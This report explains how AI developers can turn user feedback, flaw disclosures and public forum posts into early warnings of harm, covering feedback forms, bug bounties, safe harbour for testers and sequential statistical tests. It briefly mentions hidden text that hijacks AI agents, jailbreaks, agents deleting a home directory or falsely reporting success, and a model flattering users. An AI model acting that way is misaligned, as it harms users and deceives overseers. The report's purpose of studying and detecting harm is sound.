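In the ChatGPT survey, only about 17 of the 152 people who had written comments (11.2%) said OpenAI had followed up. Nearly all of those were satisfied with the response. Some participants in the eBay study doubted that anyone would read their feedback.

Frik and colleagues recommend filling in the thumb icon once the user has sent feedback, thanking them briefly, giving them 5–10 seconds to withdraw it and linking to customer support. They advise against promising a personal reply. That advice is realistic for ordinary votes, but if somebody reports a poisoning, the company should give them a case number and later tell them whether it fixed the fault, couldn't reproduce it or decided not to act, and why.

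### How far to trust the eBay study

The expert evaluators all worked for eBay, and all 13 participants used it. Nine of the participants were men, and the youngest was 36. eBay funded the Berkeley researchers' work through a grant and edited the manuscript to remove confidential information. The Berkeley researchers ran the user tests and told participants so, which should have made criticism easier.

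The study's thirteen participants were enough to discover that a label is confusing, but not to estimate how many others it would confuse. A more serious limit is that they responded to imagined problems in a prototype. The study didn't measure whether the new design raises the reporting rate or helps staff find dangerous faults sooner. A developer could test this by giving the old form to some users and the new one to others, then counting the useful safety reports from each group.

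### Flaw disclosure and bug bounties

Flaw disclosure is a separate channel for outside testers, who deliberately look for faults and send the developer documented evidence. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The practice comes from software security, where researchers commonly report weaknesses to companies so that they can be fixed before attackers exploit them. A bug bounty pays researchers for these reports.

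A good tester repeats the fault, records the steps and rules out other explanations, so a single report may be enough to justify a fix. An ordinary user may have seen the fault only once and know only what happened afterwards. But a tester who gets a chatbot to recommend bromide hasn't shown that this happens in normal use. Patients' reports can reveal that, along with what people do with the advice. Dai and colleagues add that bug bounties usually resolve faults one at a time and don't combine reports to find wider problems.

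Testers often struggle to find the right place to report a flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of questions ranged from 7 to 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, and they could have to fill in several forms to report a flaw that affected several companies' models.

Their alternative, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Testers state early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. They can send the report to several developers and public databases at once. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the tester to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The researchers have tried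 prototypes with security testers but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Bounties also cover only certain flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. The hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. The scheme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A chatbot that recommended bromide to one in fifty people who asked about salt would have a serious fault, but it wouldn't fit any of the listed categories, so the developer would still need an ordinary report channel.

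### Why testers need legal protection

To find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice, a tester has to try to get it to give some, which may break the company's rules. The company could close the tester's account or take legal action. Fear of either may discourage people from testing or from reporting what they find to the company.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies for two voluntary commitments, one to protect good-faith research from legal action if the researchers followed established disclosure practices, and another to protect the researchers' accounts from closure. It also argues that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed, since a company could use that power against an embarrassing critic. Companies reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers, which is a good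 reason to make the protection depend on following the disclosure rules. Ordinary users need this protection less because they usually come across faults without looking for them.

### A worked form for dangerous medical advice

The form below is an untested example, filled in for an invented user who received advice like that in the bromide case. Only the description of the problem is required.

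| Field | Example entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at the top | "If anyone feels ill, contact a doctor or emergency services now" | Staff may not read the report for hours |
| Who is reporting? | The user | Shows whether the person saw the answer or heard about it |
| Conversation (attached automatically, with a preview) | 14 messages, one deleted by the user | Shows what the chatbot said and what led up to it |
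| Product, version and settings (attached automatically) | Mobile app, exact model version, web search off | Lets staff test the same system |
| Time of the answer (attached automatically) | 9 November, 19:40 | Helps identify the version and measure the reporting delay |
| What was wrong? | "It told me to use sodium bromide instead of table salt" | Names the danger, which no preset category can do |
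| Type of problem | Could harm someone's health | Sends the report straight to a medical reviewer |
| Did anyone follow the advice? | Yes, for ten days | Separates harm from a near miss |
| What happened to them? | "I was confused and spent two days in hospital" | Helps staff judge how urgent the case is |
| Could anyone else be at risk? | "I shared the tip with a cooking group" | Other people may need a warning before the developer fixes the fault |
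| How did you find out it was wrong? | A hospital doctor said so | Helps the reviewer check the claim; people can report without proof |
| Contact details | Email address | Lets the reviewer ask how much bromide the user took |
| May we share this without your name? | Yes, with other developers | Other chatbots may give the same advice |
| Receipt | Case number and date of first reply | Lets the user add details or ask about progress |

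If the user's sister reported the problem through the public page, the three automatic fields would be empty. She could give the name of the chatbot and a rough date, and answer "I don't know" to the rest. Staff could use the date to narrow down which version her brother used, ask that version about salt substitutes, and invite him to send the conversation himself.

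## Turning individual reports into a warning

Some reports prove a fault by themselves. If a user attaches a conversation in which a chatbot told him to season his food with sodium bromide, staff can see that the answer was dangerous without waiting for a second report. Most reports leave more room for doubt. A user may have misremembered the answer, an illness may have had another cause, or the model may give the reported answer only once in ten million conversations.

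Some faults only become visible across many cases. Suppose a bank's lending software rejects a woman who has little debt. She suspects that it treats women more harshly, but it also rejects men with little debt, and her case alone can't show whether it rejects women more often. If women make up 40% of applicants but file 70% of the complaints about unexplained rejections, the bank has a reason to investigate.

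Enough worrying reports can justify a pause and a proper study before anyone has proved the cause. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece from October 2026, the physician Jake Scott describes how this happened with RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. In July 1999, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the cases of 15 infants who had developed a bowel obstruction after receiving it. The agency said the evidence suggested a link but didn't establish one, and it recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

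### Deciding in advance what a pattern will trigger

Dai, Raji and colleagues call their general version of this process aggregated individual reporting. People affected by one particular system report specific experiences with it. Whoever runs the process aggregates the reports over time, and certain results lead to an action. They give four examples, of which only the first is a full working system:

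| System | Who collects reports | Pattern that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | US health agencies | A side effect appears more often than usual | Further studies and public notice |
| A bank's lending algorithm (hypothetical) | A non-profit | Financially healthy applicants from one group get more rejections | Gather evidence for a discrimination case |
| AI scribe | The hospital | The scribe tends to make errors with medicines that patients take on a schedule | Feedback to the supplier and guidelines for clinicians |
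| ChatGPT (speculative) | OpenAI | The newest model flatters users dangerously and on a wide scale | Restore the previous version and examine why internal tests missed the fault |

It helps to write down, before any reports arrive, what pattern of reports will trigger action and what that action will be. A product team that has just launched a new version will find reasons to doubt a pattern that would force a withdrawal. The same team may also overreact to one vivid story in the newspapers.

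An operator can base a warning on a formal statistical test for one kind of harm, or on patterns found by reading through groups of similar reports. In the hospital scribe project, researchers used software to sort physicians' comments into clusters after the fact. That approach can reveal problems nobody had thought to test for, but unlike a formal test, it gives no stated risk of a false alarm. A developer with enough staff should do both, and should still act on a single confirmed case if the harm is severe.

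### Two US databases that treat reports differently

The RotaShield reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC runs with the US Food and Drug Administration. According to the CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, anyone can file a report, even if they aren't sure the vaccine caused the problem. Healthcare providers and manufacturers must report certain events by law. Staff look for "signals", meaning unusual patterns or unusually high numbers of one kind of event. When they find one, scientists may study it further in other systems with better data.

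Most reported events turn out, after investigation, to be unrelated to vaccination. The database still serves its purpose, which is to show scientists where to look. Reading the raw count as a count of injuries would be a serious problem, though, and the CDC says the public data have caused this confusion.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, built its complaint database to handle complaints individually. It sends each complaint to the bank or other company, which has to respond. This helps the person complaining, but a bank can answer a thousand complaints one at a time and keep making the same mistake. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had come from insights in the database, although academic researchers had found troubling trends in it.

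That judgement may be a little harsh, because outsiders did some of the aggregation that the bureau's design left out. *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how the published complaints used to help reveal problems and bring accountability, and how they informed several stories by the news organisation ProPublica, which published the article. Outsiders could do this because they could read what people had written.

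In August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said it would stop publishing consumers' complaint narratives because they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). It is also dropping its data visualisations. Consumer advocates quoted in Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* warn that the public will find it harder to see patterns of misconduct. Vaccine reports are also one-sided, but the CDC publishes them with a warning about what they can't prove.

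An AI developer can use both designs by sending the same report to a support agent, who helps the person, and to an analyst, who adds it to the count.

### What outsiders have collected

People without access to a company's data can sometimes collect their own. In September 2020 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. By Mozilla's count, 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 of them filed 3,362 reports. YouTube's recommendations had led people to 71% of the reported videos, and people were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

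Mozilla also knew how many videos its volunteers had watched, so it could calculate rates. *YouTube Regrets* gives 11.0 regrets per 10,000 videos in countries where English is the primary language and 17.5 elsewhere, or 60% more. The margins of error are far too small for chance to explain the gap, but a difference in reporting might explain part of it. Fewer than one in twenty volunteers reported anything, and those in Brazil or Germany may have been more willing to report a video. Mozilla's explanation is that YouTube seemed to have introduced its stricter policies in English-speaking countries first.

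YouTube responded to the study in public statements but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the study had any further effect.

FairFare is easier to connect to a result. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built it with a Colorado union for rideshare drivers (*FairFare*, 2025). The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. An organiser suggested measuring the "take rate", the share of each fare the platform keeps.

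The researchers first proposed putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could enter what they had paid. Drivers, whom the study was supposed to help, objected that a passenger might complain and that Uber might then deactivate their accounts. The researchers switched to a service that copied a driver's trip history from Uber with the driver's permission.

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts held 76,625 usable rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber had kept 30% of the fare on average. The drivers had guessed 55%, which the researchers compared with a figure of 33%, and thought 21% would be fair. A collection of complaints would probably have reinforced their guess. FairFare corrected it by copying every ride, including those the drivers had no complaints about, although the average still depended on which drivers had signed up.

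In June 2024, Colorado's governor signed a law requiring platforms to show drivers and passengers how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. Two union organisers told FairFare's creators, Calacci and colleagues, that it had influenced the bill's language. Dai, Raji and colleagues credit FairFare with "direct legislative impact", but Calacci and colleagues say they can't trace any specific phrase in the law to their data. They suspect the organisers were reluctant to criticise a team they hoped to keep working with. They also found that averages were often less persuasive than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more. Anyone who aggregates reports should therefore keep the individual cases, with permission to use them.

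### A test that allows constant checking

FairFare and RegretsReporter each produced an average, but a developer that wants an early warning has to keep checking reports as they arrive. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for this because it assumes that someone looks at the data only once. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that if an analyst repeats such a test after every new observation, the chance of a false alarm keeps rising and approaches 100%. A sequential test keeps that chance below a fixed limit however often the analyst checks. Researchers have since used one on Reddit posts.

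Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a sequential test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. An operator would run their recommended version like this:

1. List the groups to watch. They can overlap, and they needn't be demographic. For a medicine, one group could be everybody who received a certain batch.
2. Work out each group's share of all users, u.
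3. Choose the overrepresentation factor, β (beta). With β at 1.5, the test looks for groups whose share of reports is more than 1.5 times their share of users.
4. Choose α (alpha), the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm about any group.
5. Give every group an evidence score of zero, and update all the scores after each report.
6. Raise an alarm for any group whose score reaches ln(number of groups / α), where ln is the natural logarithm.

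The update in step 5 depends on who filed the report:

- If the person belongs to the group, add ln(1 + s × (1 − βu)).
- If not, add ln(1 − s × βu), which is negative or zero, so the score can't rise.

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much each report counts. The method sets s using earlier reports and increases it when the group keeps appearing more often than expected.

The formulas come from betting. A group's score is the logarithm of the money held by an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly βu. If the group isn't overrepresented by a factor of β, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200. With ten groups, each with its own gambler, the chance that any gambler reaches £200 is at most 10 in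 200, or 5%. The threshold for ten groups and an α of 5% is therefore ln(10 / 0.05) = ln(200), or about 5.3.

For instance, suppose people over 65 are one of ten groups and make up 10% of a chatbot's users. With β at 1.5, βu is 0.15. If we keep s at 1 for simplicity, each report from someone over 65 adds 0.615 to the group's score and every other report subtracts 0.163. If people over 65 file 23 of the first 75 reports, the group's score reaches 5.7 and the developer gets an alarm. If they file only 10% of reports, the score tends to fall.

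Watching more groups delays the alarm only a little. With 100 groups instead of ten, the threshold rises to 7.6, and if people over 65 file 30% of reports, the alarm comes after roughly 33 more reports.

### From more reports to more harm

An alarm means that a group files more than its share of reports. That could be because the system harms its members more often or because they are quicker to complain. The two possibilities multiply:

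overrepresentation = relative risk × relative over-reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative over-reporting is the number of reports the group files per harmful incident, divided by the average number. If the operator assumes that no group's relative over-reporting exceeds a limit b, then a group that is overrepresented by a factor of at least β has a relative risk of at least β / b.

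In the example Dai, Gradu and colleagues give, no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b is 1.25. The test finds a group overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. That group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

The result depends heavily on b. If b is 2, meaning a group might file twice as many reports per incident as the average, the same alarm shows only that the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 2 = 0.875, so it could be suffering less harm than average. The reports alone can't show which value of b is right.

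### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine to see how quickly the test would have worked. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm. With β at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only to 5 April, after 80 reports. The studies that confirmed young men were the worst-affected group came later, in 2021 and 2022.

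The researchers had some advantages that a developer might lack. They already knew to look for myocarditis, although doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have prompted the same search. They also had good figures on how many people had been vaccinated, which the CDC usually lacks; it describes COVID-19 as a notable exception. Even then, they had to multiply the share of young people by the share of men to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

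Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran a harder experiment on mortgages. The Markup, a news organisation, had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019 that remained after it accounted for applicants' finances. The researchers asked whether complaints could have exposed such disparities, using about 183,000 rejected applications to three of the largest lenders. Nobody had filed complaints, so they simulated them. They counted a rejection as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they monitored 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

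They tried three patterns of complaint and ran each in 100 random orders. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm and the true relative risk of the group the test flagged first.

| Who complains | Reports, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (no alarm in 1 run of 100) | 1.98 |
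| Everyone the banks rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test therefore found groups that had more harmful rejections, even when most of the complaints came from people whose rejections didn't count as harmful. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 meant the test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and rerunning the test with higher values to judge how serious the problem is. Reusing the reports this way doesn't weaken the guarantee.

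They also tried a faster test whose guarantee is only approximate. With β at 1.6 and most complaints coming from struggling applicants, it raised the alarm after an average of 271 reports instead of 1,688. But the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05, compared with 1.71 for the betting test, and a relative risk of 1.05 is hardly worth investigating. The faster test might suit a team that can check an alarm in an afternoon, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

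### If the user shares are wrong

The test assumes the operator knows each group's share of users. A developer knows how many people use its app in Spanish but may not know how many are over 65 or have kidney disease. Affected people who don't use the app are even harder to count.

A modest error in a group's estimated share of users can change how overrepresented the group looks in reports. If the developer believes that a group makes up 10% of users and it files 17.5% of reports, the group looks overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. If its real share is 12%, the factor is only 1.46. The developer can guard against this by using the highest plausible share in the test, but the alarm will then be slower. It can also choose groups it can count, such as languages, countries, subscription plans or model versions.

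For some faults, the developer should compare each group's share of reports with its share of relevant conversations rather than its share of users, much as Mozilla divided its reports by the number of videos watched. For example, people over 65 might be 10% of a chatbot's users but have 20% of its conversations about medicines. They would then file about 20% of the reports about medical errors even if the chatbot treated everyone equally well.

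### Unequal reporting rates

The assumption about over-reporting is the hardest to defend. In the mortgage simulations, the group most inclined to complain filed between 1.4 and 2.7 times the average number of reports per harmful rejection, depending on the reporting pattern. The 25% limit in the worked example would have been wrong under all three patterns. The test still flagged groups whose risk was actually higher, which is encouraging, but this result comes from one dataset with simulated complaints.

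A developer can measure reporting rates by checking how many dangerous answers users reported in a random sample of conversations. Suppose its reviewers examine random medical conversations and find 200 dangerous answers in English and 200 in Spanish. If English speakers had reported 20 of theirs and Spanish speakers five, the reporting rates are 10% and 2.5%. At those rates, 100 reports in English would point to about 1,000 dangerous answers, while 50 reports in Spanish would point to about 2,000, so Spanish speakers would have received more dangerous answers despite sending fewer reports.

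These estimates are rough because five reports out of 200 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 6%, so the 50 Spanish reports could represent between 800 and 5,000 dangerous answers. The reviewers would need a larger sample before anyone relied on the exact figure, but even this one would be reason for the developer to check its Spanish answers more closely. Reading people's conversations also raises privacy problems, so the developer should remove names first and limit who sees them.

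Low reporting rates are more dangerous than high ones because they don't trigger a warning. If a group suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report it, its share of reports looks normal. When a group files unusually few reports, the developer should sample its conversations or interview some of its members.

Reporting rates also change over time. The CDC warns that media attention can increase vaccine reports. In October 2026, the US health department announced a plan that includes reimbursing doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). In his piece for CIDRAP, Scott argues that paying for reports will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries increase. Making a chatbot's report button more prominent could likewise increase reports without any increase in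 harm. The developer should record the date of every change to its form and expect more reports afterwards. It should interpret the figures especially carefully if only some users get the new button.

### False and coordinated reports

The test can tolerate some reports of problems that didn't happen, which are usually mistakes. In the vaccine study, Dai, Gradu and colleagues set β at 2 by assuming that unharmed people in any group would file reports at no more than twice the overall average rate. If that is true, mistaken reports can't fully explain a flagged group's overrepresentation, so at least some of the harm is real.

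Organised campaigns are a bigger threat because the test assumes that reports arrive independently. In the chatbot example, nine reports in a row from people over 65 would raise an alarm at the start, so one person with nine accounts could trigger it. A campaign could also hide a real problem by sending the developer many reports from other groups, which would shrink the affected group's share.

The CFPB has had a similar problem. Its complaints rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, and it blamed abuse by credit-repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The bureau then changed its portal. Some of those complaints may still have been justified, since a person who pays a firm to complain can have a real mistake on their credit record.

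Developers can make false reports harder to use without shutting out groups that organise for good reasons, such as patients who compare answers and complain together. Some practical measures are:

- Attach each report to a real conversation, and count each person once for the same fault.
- Merge reports about the same event. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports on events that somebody had already reported, and a careless analyst would count these as new cases.
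- Read anonymous reports, but leave them out of the score, because nobody can tell how many people sent them.
- Check a random sample of the reports behind every alarm before doing anything that would be hard to reverse.

If the sample contains 50 reports with nearly identical wording and no conversation attached, staff should suspect a campaign. They should still try to reproduce the fault, which will usually take less time than working out who organised the complaints.

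### Small groups wait longer

If two groups are equally overrepresented, the test tends to flag the larger one first. Suppose people who write to the chatbot in Somali are 1% of its users and file 3% of the reports. They are overrepresented by a factor of three, like the people over 65 who were 10% of users and filed 30% of reports. With the same settings, the test flags the older users after about 75 reports in total and the Somali speakers after about 900.

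The developer can shorten the wait by dividing α unequally. It could give half of the 5% risk of a false alarm to Somali speakers and share the other half among the other nine groups, instead of giving each of the ten groups a tenth. The Somali alarm would then come after about 620 reports, while the alarm for people over 65 would come after about 83 instead of 75. This trade-off seems worthwhile if the developer has reason to think its model is weak in Somali. The developer has to choose the split before it sees the reports, or the guarantee no longer holds.

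Even 620 reports is far too many to wait for if the chatbot is recommending lethal doses. For small groups, somebody who reads the group's language should look at every serious report as it arrives. The test can then be used to look for milder faults that are hard to recognise from a single report.

### When the system changes during the test

The basic version of the test assumes that the pattern of reports stays the same, but developers update their models every few weeks. An update can introduce a fault after a long quiet period, which delays the alarm. In the chatbot example, with s fixed at 1, 200 ordinary reports would lower the score for people over 65 to about −17. If an update then tripled their share of reports, the alarm would take about 310 further reports instead of 75. Adjusting s, as the method does, reduces this delay but doesn't remove it.

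The remedy is to start a new set of scores with every update, which is another reason to attach the exact model version to each report. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With 26 updates a year and an α of 5% each time, the developer should be prepared for about one false alarm a year. It can accept that or use a smaller α. It should also keep one set of scores running across versions, with its own share of α, because a version that receives only 40 reports before it is replaced may never trigger an alarm by itself. An outside organisation often cannot restart its scores at the right time, because developers rarely disclose which dated version a chatbot is running.

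The test can't detect an update that harms every group equally, because each group's share of the reports stays the same even as the total rises. VAERS staff can catch this kind of change because they compare the number of reports with the number they would normally expect. Dai, Gradu and colleagues say their method could in principle use such a baseline, but somebody would first have to work out how to interpret it when reporting rates differ.

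In the meantime, a developer can treat the users of each model version as a group. If 5% of users have the new version and they file 15% of the reports, the test can flag that version even if it harms users of different ages and languages at similar rates. This works only while some people are still using the old version.

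## Reading public posts and usage records for early signs

A man who has started using ChatGPT as his therapist may see nothing to report, but he may still write about it on a public forum, and the developer has a record of the conversations. Posts and usage records can reveal changes in how people use a system before anyone complains, including ones nobody thought to ask about. But people aren't writing for a safety team, so an analyst has to work out what a change means.

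### How PuLSE watches a forum

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They excluded very short posts and those with fewer than two comments, which left 137,154 posts by 89,346 users, or about 125 posts a day.

They then designed PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), a method for monitoring a forum as posts arrive. An operator would run it like this:

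1. Convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find a fixed number of topics that together describe the posts so far. Nobody supplies the topics. A language model reads example posts and gives each topic a name, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".
3. Choose which topics to watch.
4. Each day, compare each watched topic's share of new posts with its share before the watch began.
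5. Raise an alert when there is enough evidence that the share has grown by more than a set margin.
6. Keep checking whether the topics still describe new posts well. When they don't, find a new set using all the posts to date.

Steps 5 and 6 rely on sequential tests. The researchers used 64 topics, a margin of 5% and a 10% risk of a false alarm. The margin is relative, so a topic that began at 1% of posts would have to exceed 1.05%.

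They found the first set of topics in posts up to 23 March 2023. The method then replaced the set only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025, so the forum's main subjects were fairly stable. But the April 2025 replacement dropped the topic for medical questions, even though a separate analysis found that posts about medical conditions had become more common over the three years. A safety team should therefore keep watching a few topics it has chosen itself, whatever the software finds.

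### The rise in posts about therapy and attachment

Before testing PuLSE, the researchers looked back over all three years using a longer list of topics. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. For both topics, the best-fitting trend turned upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

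That date is less precise than it looks. The researchers allowed a trend to change only on one of 12 model release dates, so they couldn't have detected a rise that started three weeks before GPT-4o's release. They also point out that ChatGPT gained a memory feature in April 2024, and they don't claim to prove that GPT-4o caused the increase.

The two topics mostly involved different people. Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, only 364 were about both. People who wrote only about therapy mentioned privacy more often, and a fifth of their posts described a benefit. Those who wrote only about attachment were over six times as likely to complain that ChatGPT had recently got worse. A developer that treated both groups as "emotional users" might fix the privacy settings but still upset the attached users with its next update.

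### 2% of messages and 30% of complaints

In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and their academic co-authors reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai, Garcia and colleagues compared this figure with complaints on Reddit in the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Of that week's 4,898 posts, 1,332 were complaints about GPT-5, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of those, or 30.5%, involved therapy, companionship or a sense of loss.

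Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If someone sends ChatGPT nine questions about spreadsheets and one message about his divorce, only a tenth of his messages are emotional, but that may be the conversation he would miss most. People also post when they feel strongly. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, attached users lost a voice they valued, so they had more reason to complain than someone who wanted a formula corrected. Some were already campaigning to get GPT-4o back.

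The result also depends on the unit counted. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. It classified 22% of conversations as being about health, and a fifth of those as emotional support. Emotional support therefore made up about 4.4% of all conversations, more than twice OpenAI's figure, though the definitions, people and period also differ.

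Dai, Garcia and colleagues regard the gap between 1.9% and 30.5% as some evidence of how much emotional use matters to people, which seems fair. The gap doesn't mean that 30% of users were attached to GPT-4o, or that the attachment was bad for them. But a small share of messages is a poor reason for a developer to ignore a use before changing the product.

### Whether PuLSE would have worked live

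When the researchers replayed the posts in order, PuLSE first raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024. That was five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew a version of the model that flattered users excessively.

But the researchers already knew that therapy would matter, and they chose the topics to test by hand. An alert about "gratitude towards ChatGPT" would have come at about the same time, and they doubt anyone would have thought it important. They tested only topics related to therapy, so the replay doesn't show how many other alerts staff would have had to handle that year, though a margin of only 5% would probably have produced many.

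The result also depended on having the right set of topics. The first set included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it described later posts so poorly that it never produced an alert. The October alert came from the set found in April 2024. The replay also had smaller advantages over a live system. For example, the researchers filtered posts using comment counts from January 2026, which a live system wouldn't have on the day a post appeared.

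The alert would have been less surprising than it sounds, because OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, and The Washington Post had covered AI therapy four days before the alert. PuLSE would have added evidence that the use was growing. That could have justified interviewing users or testing how GPT-4o responded to people in distress, but it wouldn't have shown that anyone had come to harm.

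The replay therefore shows that the signal was in the posts by autumn 2024, but not that a team would have noticed it among the other alerts or acted on it. A live trial could test both. The researchers now run a website that analyses new posts daily. An operator could record which topics it is watching, the date of every alert and what staff did about it, then count the useful alerts after a year. Somebody could also read the forum, which gets 125 posts a day. Software is more useful for noticing slow trends and for sources too large to read.

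### Google's search for harm in 5.7 million posts

PuLSE follows the growth of topics on one forum. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a Google-led team (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for descriptions of harm from any AI product. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A Gemini model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe an AI harm or serious distress about one. It summarised each post, extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks" and merged the duplicates. It then sorted the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

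To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. They reported a precision of 0.70, meaning that 70% of the accepted posts were about harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts were not. The team tolerated these errors to miss as few harm posts as possible, and reported a recall of 0.97, meaning that the filter caught 97% of the harm posts in the sample.

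The recall figure is probably too high. The filter rejected far more posts than it accepted, but the sample contained equal numbers of each. The reported figures imply that the filter wrongly rejected one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample. At that rate, across all the rejected posts (up to 5.1 million), it would have missed about 100,000 harm posts, and its recall would be about 80%. One mistake in 50 is too few for a firm estimate, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 99%. Checking a few thousand rejected posts would give a firm estimate with fairly little effort.

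Most of the posts the filter found described ordinary problems. The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, 16% as hallucinations and other errors, and 14% as psychological distress. A post could have more than one label.

### What the expert list missed

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 in a risk list that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had compiled. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight and missed three. In the other direction, several harms on Reddit had no counterpart on the MIT list:

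- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion;
- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay;
- products that use people's data for training without proper consent;
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI before it is ready.

The posts also revealed distinct problems within broad categories. About 74,000 posts concerned privacy, and they described four problems, ranging from leaked personal details to workplace monitoring. Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, increased steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others said an agent had reported success without doing the job. A developer could respond to these complaints by providing a log of the agent's actions and a way to undo them.

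Experts were better at identifying harms that individuals seldom experience or can't trace to a product. The Reddit categories included neither the concentration of power nor weapons development. Some posts discussed such subjects, but too few for the model to create a category. Because the method kept only the most common phrases, it could also miss a rare but lethal fault. A safety team should search for such faults separately.

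Some of the growth in the data may come from how Rowe and colleagues chose the forums. They took the 1,000 with the highest proportions of harm posts in May and June 2026, then collected the same forums' earlier posts. This method could miss forums that were full of complaints in early 2025 but had since gone quiet. Sudden spikes are more convincing than the overall growth. Posts about losing an AI companion jumped in August 2025 and February 2026, within days of OpenAI withdrawing GPT-4o, first temporarily and then for good.

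### Who posts, and whether a person wrote it

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and highly educated, and many are American. More than 70% of the harm posts in the Google-led study were about the person posting, so people harmed by someone else's use of AI may be hard to find in such posts. In *Who is the public?* (2026), Jessica Dai, who led the PuLSE study, writes that "ChatGPT users" is a very particular choice of public.

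Analysts can't easily correct for this because anonymous posts rarely give the author's age or background. They can add other sources, such as app reviews, support tickets and forums in other languages. The Google-led team says its method will accept any such text, but the team hasn't tested its accuracy in languages other than English. Within one forum, a change over time is usually better evidence than the level at any one time, as long as the mix of people posting stays about the same.

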